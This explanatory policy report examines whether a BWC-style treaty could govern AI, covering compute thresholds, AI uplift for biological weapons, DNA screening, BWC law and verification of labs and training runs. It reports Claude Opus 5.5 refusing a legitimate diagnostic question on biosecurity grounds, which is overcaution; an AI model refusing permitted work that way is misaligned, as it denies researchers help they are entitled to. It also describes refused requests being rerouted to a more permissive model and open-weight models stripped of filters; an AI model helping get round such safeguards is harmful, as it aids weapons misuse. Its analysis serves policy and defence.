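The highest figure in the table below comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level. A treaty would need a measure close to this one, but the figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

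Two other estimates draw on the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a gain of about 3 times a year from the falling prices of open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the newest estimate, combines one estimate for running models with three for training them and gets about 2.5 times a year. Making models cheaper to run does not reduce the compute needed to train them, but it lets more people use a model once they have a copy.

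| Source | What it measures | Gain per year (range, where given) | What a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take after two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training a small model on fixed data | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, excluding distilled models | 6× (1–50×) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
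| Epoch AI | All training; a personal best guess | 10× (2–50×) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI | Least training compute yet used to reach a level | 60× | 2.8 × 10²² |

Part of the disagreement may come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains from better algorithms are much larger for big training runs than for small ones, and that most of them come from the switch to the transformer, the design current language models use. If this pattern holds, someone with little compute benefits less than the headline rates suggest, and a compute threshold would become outdated more slowly for small groups than for large companies. But the experiments were far smaller than modern training runs, so applying the findings to modern models requires a long extrapolation.

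Even the moderate estimates pose a problem for a treaty reviewed on the BWC's timetable, roughly every five years. Over that period, a threefold annual gain compounds to 243 times, and a sixfold annual gain to nearly 7,800 times. Miotti's draft avoids this problem by having the parties review the threshold at least once a year and letting a new agency adjust it, but governments would then be accepting a limit without knowing its future value. The estimates support Lewis's doubt that anyone yet understands AI well enough to set durable thresholds.

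Lowering the limit each year also has a drawback, because it brings smaller and smaller data centres under the treaty. Barnett expects that controlling AI by limiting compute will become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He proposes restricting research that makes AI more capable or easier to train on scattered chips. That goes further than the BWC, which does not ban research as such.

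### Could the BWC's purpose test govern AI?

A purpose test would avoid threshold decay because it contains no number. The test in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for half a century, and negotiators might copy its wording to forbid AI models "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification.

This would work for a narrow class of models. If a government trained a model on data from its own weapons tests to design biological agents for military use, the model would have no peaceful justification, whatever its size. The BWC's ban on equipment designed for hostile use arguably covers such a model already, so the new rule would mostly make that explicit.

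The Biological Weapons Convention's test would not work for general-purpose models, because it uses type and quantity as evidence of intent. A very large stock of anthrax is suspicious in itself, but the type of model and the number of copies don't show what a state intends. The same model can be equally useful to a hospital and a weapons laboratory, and a thousand copies may only mean that it is popular. The nearest equivalent to quantity would be the computing power a state uses to design pathogens, relative to the size of its medical research. Other states could measure this only if they could tell what was running in its data centres.

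An AI treaty would also have to name the particular hostile purposes it forbids. The BWC can forbid every hostile use of a biological agent because its parties have given up germ warfare entirely, but they still pursue military AI, and the leading powers are unlikely to give it up. Biological weapons are the obvious purpose to name, since most states have already renounced them, but a rule limited to that purpose would not cover other military uses of AI.

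Finally, a purpose test permits any capability, however dangerous, as long as the holder's intentions are peaceful. This is acceptable under the BWC because a vaccine maker rarely needs enough of an agent to harm a city. But an AI company may have a peaceful reason to build a model that could help a stranger make a weapon, and the danger begins when the stranger gets access. Only a rule about what the model can do, or who may use it, would apply before then.

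## Where the two meet: AI-assisted biological weapons

How badly a treaty needs such a rule depends on how much AI helps someone design, make or use a biological weapon. Specialists call this help "uplift", meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine and a library. Uplift varies from person to person, so an explanation of a basic laboratory method may help a student a lot but a virologist not at all.

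### Beginners, specialists and two kinds of model

General language models such as Claude and GPT answer questions in ordinary language. They can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed or write software to analyse the results. Biological design tools such as ESM3 are trained on genetic sequences and protein structures, and produce new ones. Users must know what to ask for and need a laboratory to test the output. Beginners therefore have more to gain from language models, while design tools are more useful to trained groups and states.

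How much a language model helps also depends on the user's training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, scientists from neighbouring disciplines can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, whereas specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Governments worry about beginners because there are so many of them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the few people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise to do it. If AI supplied that expertise, more of these people could make a serious attempt.

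### What happened when beginners tried

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and trained them all for four hours in using language models. They then randomly assigned 76 people to a group that had only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, were off.

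Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus not known to cause disease. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't show that AI was useless. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting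 a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that a beginner with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering beginners, having no effect, or doubling their chance of success.

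*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on some readers' conclusion that the result proved hands-on skill is the real barrier. It re-examines the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Many of the others failed at a step that needs only a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it.

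Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, but this finding covers only the models' advice, not what people do with it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, all of which a real attempt would require.

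Computer-based tests give much more alarming results. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on a set of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity as beginners with only the internet.

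Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored 22% on one virology test, beginners using language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human involved. The models may have outscored the beginners partly because they were newer than the ones the beginners used. But the gap also suggests that beginners get only some of the benefit if they don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

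Automation could eventually make a beginner's lack of laboratory skill matter less. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, which ran more than 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients, so the system was far from working unsupervised.

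AI agents are also still poor at choosing the next step in a laboratory project. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five of them the records of 20 real projects, none related to weapons, and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint, so this weakness might not last long.

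The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The advantage from current models is probably larger, but no one has measured it.

### Genomes designed by AI

The clearest advance in design tools involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In work made public in 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute composed complete phage genomes using two models called Evo, which learn from genomes much as a language model learns from text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the roughly 300 designs they tried produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*.

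Earlier tools had mostly designed single proteins, so a complete working genome was a step forward, but it is still far from a weapon against people. The phage that served as the template has a genome of about 5,400 letters, while the smallpox virus has nearly 190,000, and a virus that infects humans must also get past an immune system. The researchers were specialists, yet they had to build and test their candidates to find the few that worked. The result is therefore better evidence of what a well-equipped team might do in future than of what a beginner could do now.

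### What developers have found

AI companies set their own thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It rated a model "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic also treats novel biological weapons as a separate threat in its risk reports.

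A model can be over such a threshold without its developer having shown that it is dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but that it cannot give the same assurance about its current ones.

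The September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could have supported a weapons programme. All of them were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withholds their names and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

Anthropic's filters stopped only some of the work. They blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, but the platform that relayed the request began sending refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model. A bird-flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. Two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the filter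 to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to judge specialists' work on new compounds.

The randomised trial provides the least evidence about the kind of people involved in these cases. The cases also show how hard it would be for a company to apply the general-purpose criterion, since a careful scientist in a weapons programme would describe the work as vaccine research. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

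### Control points between a model and a weapon

A person who gets a dangerous idea from an AI model still needs biological material, equipment and time, so governments can intervene at several points. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate subjects for regulation.

**Safeguards on models.** A company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5. The classifier also catches some questions from honest researchers, who then get answers from the less capable model.

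Such safeguards depend on the company applying them everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and no law had required anyone to check for it.

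Open-weight models largely defeat this kind of control. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. The developer never sees the requests, cannot ban the user and cannot recall the file. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a test in which a researcher put a legitimate question about diagnosing infections to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered, and an expert rated the best of their answers above that of Claude Opus 5. One question and one judge can't establish how capable open models are in general, but the test illustrates the problem. Safeguards on a closed model delay access to a dangerous capability only until an open model has it too, so a treaty that relied on them would need a rule about publishing parameters.

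Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but they published the model's parameters, and further training on a small amount of data might restore part of what they had left out. Restrictions on access to the data itself could last longer. Many pathogen genomes have been public for years, though, so these restrictions would mainly protect new experimental results, such as measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily.

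Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed AI model, an open one or none. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American screening system back to that experiment. Companies started screening voluntarily. An older estimate in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* puts the share of the synthesis business held by a consortium of American, European and Chinese firms at about 80%.

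On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

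The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, and these include most of the people a government would want to stop. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, as do the scientists, technologists and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the many benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

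AI design tools also make screening harder, because a new sequence might work like a known toxin without closely resembling it. NTI therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which will approve the screening systems, to have the authority to test them against AI-designed sequences.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening may spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, observes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have started similar efforts, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell in the United States. A supplier with no American customers lacks that incentive, but a treaty could cover it if its own government joined.

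### Does the Biological Weapons Convention already cover this?

A weapons programme violates Article I of the BWC whether or not it uses AI. A design that exists only as a computer file is harder to judge. Article I forbids states to "develop" biological weapons, and development normally starts with a design, so a military laboratory that used AI to design a toxin for hostile use would have a very weak legal case even if it never made the toxin. But the convention allows work for protective purposes, so the laboratory would say that it was predicting what an enemy might make, and other states would have no suspicious quantity of material to cite as evidence of hostile intent.

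Governments are much more likely to disagree about models that other people might misuse. One example would be a company publishing an open-weight model that gives serious help in making a pathogen, while its government knows this and does nothing.

The case that the government has broken the BWC begins with Article III, which forbids a party "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire biological weapons. The words "in any way" are broad enough to include instructions and software, and the review conferences have read the article as covering help to terrorist groups too. Article IV also requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory, and a government is hardly preventing this if it lets anyone download the means to do it.

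A case about a different treaty gives this reading some support. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to do what it reasonably can from the moment it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A government that had read the results of its own tests of a model would find it hard to claim that it did not know of the risk.

The argument that releasing a model does not breach Article III is stronger, at least for a model with many peaceful uses. Article III binds states, and under the general law of state responsibility a private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special circumstances, such as when the state directed or controlled it. A government that merely fails to stop a release has not itself assisted anyone. Even if a state agency published the model, "assist" normally implies knowing what the recipient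 intends, and an agency that makes the same file available to millions of people does not know that. If "assist" did not require this knowledge, a state university that published a virology textbook might be in breach.

Article IV avoids the problem of the private company, but it applies only within a party's own territory or under its jurisdiction or control. If a company in California releases a model and a group in another country uses it to make a weapon, the weapon is not being developed in the United States, so the duty to prevent it falls on the other country. The International Court of Justice also said that its reasoning on genocide did not set a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. Article IV requires only "necessary" measures, and each party initially decides for itself what is necessary. A government could cite the laboratory trial to argue that restricting models is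 not.

Developing countries have long complained that export controls violate Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers peaceful exchange. They could make the same complaint about a ban on open-weight models.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 narrows the gap slightly. It binds all states, including those outside the BWC, and requires them to control "related materials" that could be used to make biological weapons. The resolution's definition includes technology, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement, or a national control list, already covers it. A state that put certain biological AI models on its export-control list would therefore have to control them effectively, but the resolution does not require any state to list them.

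On balance, the BWC forbids states from using AI for a biological weapon and from knowingly giving a model to someone else's weapons programme. It probably does not forbid them from allowing the public release of a model that might help a stranger make one. An agreed interpretation could tighten these rules somewhat, but a clear duty to test models before release, or to withhold the parameters of dangerous ones, would need new law.

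### How far a treaty on the overlap would reach

A treaty limited to AI-assisted biological weapons might require developers to test whether their models help people make such weapons, and to restrict access to any that do. It might also require DNA suppliers in every country to screen their orders.

On the AI side, this would affect at most a few dozen makers of general models, and only the part of their business that concerns biology. It would also cover academic groups that build biological design tools, many of which are trained with far less compute than any existing threshold. The treaty would not limit the size of training runs or address most of the other reasons for regulating AI. Biology is only one of seven kinds of misuse covered in Anthropic's September report, which also includes cyberattacks, surveillance and conventional weapons.

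The treaty would also cover some biological work done without AI, because a supplier screening a DNA order cannot tell whether AI was involved. But it would not cover stockpiles, means of delivery, or weapons made from natural strains or from cultures a laboratory already holds. The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo's attempts, for example, needed neither AI nor mail-order DNA.

The overlap treaty would therefore constrain individuals and small groups most, because they depend on other people's models and suppliers. A government with its own virologists, pathogen collection, DNA-synthesis machines and private copy of an AI model could run a weapons programme without facing any of these controls.

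## What inspectors could check in laboratories and data centres

Catching a government like that would take verification, the procedures that parties to a treaty use to check that the others are keeping it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sets two requirements that are in tension. Verification must catch cheats quickly and reliably, because otherwise each state has a reason to cheat before the others do. But it must not cost so much, or expose so many military and commercial secrets, that states refuse to accept it.

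How quickly inspectors need to detect cheating depends on what is being made. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if a state diverts enough plutonium for a bomb, since turning the plutonium into a weapon takes weeks. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria in days, so even monthly visits could miss it. Training a large AI model takes months, which gives inspectors more time to detect the run before it ends.

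Baker finds no known major failure among the strongest nuclear inspection systems, though successful cheating would have gone uncounted. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA at first concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most famously in Iraq. Inspectors therefore have to check a state's declarations and look for anything it left out.

### A programme hidden among vaccine plants

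Soviet leaders hid much of their biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation they founded in the early 1970s, whose institutes and factories also did real medical work. Other governments had little evidence of the programme until April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and for years some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not work in the city until 1992. They mapped where the victims had been on a single day in April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

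From 1987 the BWC's parties exchanged annual confidence-building reports, and Soviet officials filed theirs while the Soviet weapons programme continued. The other parties learned of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev for access, and in January 1991 experts from both countries visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, including a chamber for explosive tests at Obolensk, south of Moscow. Their hosts denied that any of it was for weapons.

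In September 1992, after Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's non-military biological sites, and later the military ones. American and British teams went to Russian plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, its main military biological institutes have never admitted foreign inspectors.

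The visitors could see what a plant was able to make, but a vaccine manufacturer might have owned much of the same equipment. They learned about the plant's purpose mostly from people who had worked in the programme.

### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

Iraq's weapons programme and the end of the Cold War led the BWC's parties to reconsider verification at their 1991 review conference. They asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and finished its *Summary Report* (1993) at the last session.

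VEREX examined 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as reading a country's scientific publications, comparing trade records and taking satellite photographs. Others needed access to a site, where inspectors might interview staff, look for key equipment, audit records, take samples, examine workers medically, or leave instruments behind for continuous monitoring. The experts asked how well each measure separated banned work from permitted work, and whether it might expose commercial secrets.

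According to a summary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993), the VEREX experts agreed that the measures could increase confidence "to varying degrees", but that nobody should rely on any one of them alone. Combinations looked better because one measure can supply information that another misses. For example, an inspector who sees a fermenter can't tell what was in it last month, but purchase records for growth medium might show that the plant had produced far more bacteria than it sold. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) adds that VEREX also acknowledged technical shortcomings, including equipment that was not yet on the market.

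In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. It held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Delegates put disputed wording in square brackets, and Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs in the last version of the draft. The chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then wrote a compromise text. It would have required states to declare sites such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants, opened a random selection of declared sites to short visits, and allowed a state to request an investigation of a suspected breach.

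On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the compromise. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal their secrets. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, thinks the chemical industry accepted inspectors under the CWC partly out of "historical guilt" over chemical weapons, which biotechnology companies did not feel.

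Many delegations criticised the decision, some harshly, but it was not a surprise. Other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and most Western governments had already stopped calling the protocol "verification". In May, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the bracketed draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that the American administration was divided and never seriously studied alternatives. They also note that, once there was no longer a text to sign, some states that had seemed to delay the talks became keen advocates of verification.

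Mahley was right about hidden sites, because random visits to declared vaccine plants would not have led anyone to a laboratory that a government had kept off its list. But Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and a weak protocol would at least have given the BWC some inspectors whose powers the parties could later extend. Such a protocol might also have given false reassurance about a country like the Soviet Union, and nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

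Verification returned to the BWC's agenda only in 2022. The draft report now before the BWC's working group would create another group to develop measures for checking compliance. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in this part of the draft. The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

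### What states report now

Until then, the parties depend mostly on each other's confidence-building reports. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI found that by 1993 only 58 of more than 130 parties had ever filed one, and only 12 had filed in all seven annual rounds. More parties file now. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the support unit's 2025 annual report, which shows that 113 parties had filed. The convention had 188 parties in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025), so 60% had filed. But 74 of the 113 restricted their reports, so outside researchers can read only 39.

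Even complete reports would not reveal every weapons programme. Researchers at King's College London and VERTIC, a non-profit that studies verification, have applied a technique from the nuclear field, acquisition path analysis, to biological weapons. They map the possible routes from obtaining an organism to making a weapon, list the signs an observer might notice along each route, and ask which measures would detect those signs. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), reports that when the researchers applied this method to hypothetical weapons programmes, the existing reports did not capture every case.

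### Why most alarms would be false

Screening laboratories for suspicious activity may not solve this problem. Suppose that five of the 10,000 laboratories capable of weapons work are doing it, and that screening, whether by software or a short visit, flags 90% of the illicit laboratories (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the honest ones (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and 95% is probably generous because weapons work looks so much like medical work.

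Suppose 5 of 10,000 laboratories are illicit, and an inspection method flags 90% of illicit laboratories and 5% of honest ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 illicit laboratories and about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the method would have to clear about 99.95% of honest laboratories.

Screening would still show investigators where to start, because a flagged laboratory has about a 1 in 112 chance of being illicit, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a laboratory picked at random. If they applied a second, equally accurate check to the flagged laboratories, about 4 illicit ones and 25 honest ones would remain, so about one flag in seven would be correct. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, but an honest laboratory that works on anthrax vaccine would probably fail both for the same reason.

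Five hundred site visits would be about twice as many as the OPCW makes to chemical plants worldwide in a normal year. The political problem with false alarms would be worse than the workload, because any accused government could truthfully reply that more than 99% of flagged laboratories are innocent.

### Checking a large training run

Large AI training runs are much easier to find. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would need about 29,000 such chips. If each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use.

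Inspectors would start with an inventory of chips. Since a few factories make nearly all the best ones, a treaty body could record serial numbers at the factory and follow each chip to a declared data centre. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. Missing chips might mean that someone is building a hidden data centre. This method would work less well for chips that companies bought before the treaty, because nobody has a complete record of where they are.

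The next step is to monitor each site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs, would require parties to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. The checks could measure power, heat and network traffic. A power meter shows that 29,000 chips are busy but not what they are doing. Network traffic is a better clue, because chips that train a large model together must exchange results constantly, while chips that answer users' questions can work in smaller groups.

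Another option in the draft treaty is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run a finished model but not train a large new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as promising, because it seems harder to fake than other simple measurements and could probably use existing technology, but warns of many drawbacks. One difficulty is that much of today's training consists of letting a model attempt problems and adjusting it based on the results, and from the outside these attempts look a lot like ordinary use.

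Inspectors would need the developer's records to find out what the chips computed. A developer can save a snapshot of the model's parameters every few hours, along with a log of the data and code used in between. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random and repeat the computation from the starting snapshot on chips that both sides trust. If the result matches the next snapshot, apart from tiny rounding differences, that part of the record is probably true.

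Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of a run. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat *n* intervals, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5% of the intervals false and 60 repeated, the chance is about 95%. For a run with 1,000 intervals, this would take 6% of the original computing. A developer who falsified only one interval in 1,000 would usually escape detection, but could not hide much computing that way.

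Repeating declared work cannot reveal undeclared work, so inspectors would also have to estimate the total computation. Suppose power meters show that the chips were busy enough to do 10²⁶ operations, but the developer's records account for only 6 × 10²⁵. The developer would have to explain the other 4 × 10²⁵. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes doing both, using physically secured chips to reproduce the declared work and sensors such as power meters to estimate the total. It also proposes checking test results, which matters for biology because a developer could otherwise report a safety test on one model and release another.

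Finding undeclared data centres is a separate task. Satellites can spot a large site's power lines and cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies or employees might report sites that satellites miss. Baker explains that the IAEA similarly relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear plants.

Inspectors could count chips and read meters today. Methods for repeating parts of a training run without exposing its secrets are much less developed, and the draft treaty leaves a future technical body to develop better ones. Baker is fairly optimistic that states could accept such inspections if researchers first developed secure and affordable methods. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of the inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other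 where their nuclear weapons bases were, which makes it hard to argue that a data centre's location is too sensitive to disclose.

The comparison with inspecting warheads is weaker for the models themselves. An inspector can't leave with a copy of a warhead, but monitoring equipment connected to a data centre might be able to send out a model's parameters. The host would have to trust that the equipment was not doing this, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host had not tampered with the equipment.

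### What data-centre inspectors would miss

Smaller training runs become a problem as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, the middle estimate in the earlier comparison, after two years someone could train an equally capable model with about 800 chips instead of 29,000. Developers are also getting better at spreading one run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore casts doubt on whether a treaty could safely exempt data centres with hundreds or low thousands of chips. Without such an exemption, inspectors would have to check many more ordinary sites and would get many more false alarms, as they would in biology.

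Specialised biological models need even less computing power to train. At the same speed per chip, two chips could train the smallest version of ESM3, a protein-design model, in a little over three months. No plausible data-centre inspection system would detect so few chips.

Inspectors would also miss copies of finished models. Even if they confirmed that a company had trained a model legally, a government could run a published or stolen copy in a military building, where nobody would record the questions users asked it.

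Inspectors could do a little more about models that companies run for customers, by checking that a company's own biological filters are switched on. Anthropic's contractor platforms went without those filters for about a year, and an outside auditor who compared the list of platforms with the list of active filters would probably have noticed the gap much sooner. Checking what customers ask would be harder, because power readings don't distinguish a question about a vaccine from one about a weapon, and reading customers' conversations would be a huge invasion of privacy.

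### The American plan to verify the BWC with AI

The United States has also suggested using AI to check compliance. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Most delegates had not expected such a proposal from the United States because it had rejected the protocol in 2001.

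Very little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) recounts that the White House published no plan. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings that December and instead held a lunchtime event on the 15th. The official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics for discussion.

At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The Trench, whose writer has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, says that the American speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone could make such a system trustworthy.

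In 2026 the United Nations did more public work on the subject than the United States. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) announced an online briefing for February on frontier AI and the BWC, and in August the institute and the BWC's support unit brought researchers together to present practical tools. The United States does not appear to have published a design for its system. Its objection in August to "legally-binding" wording also makes it unclear what powers the system would have.

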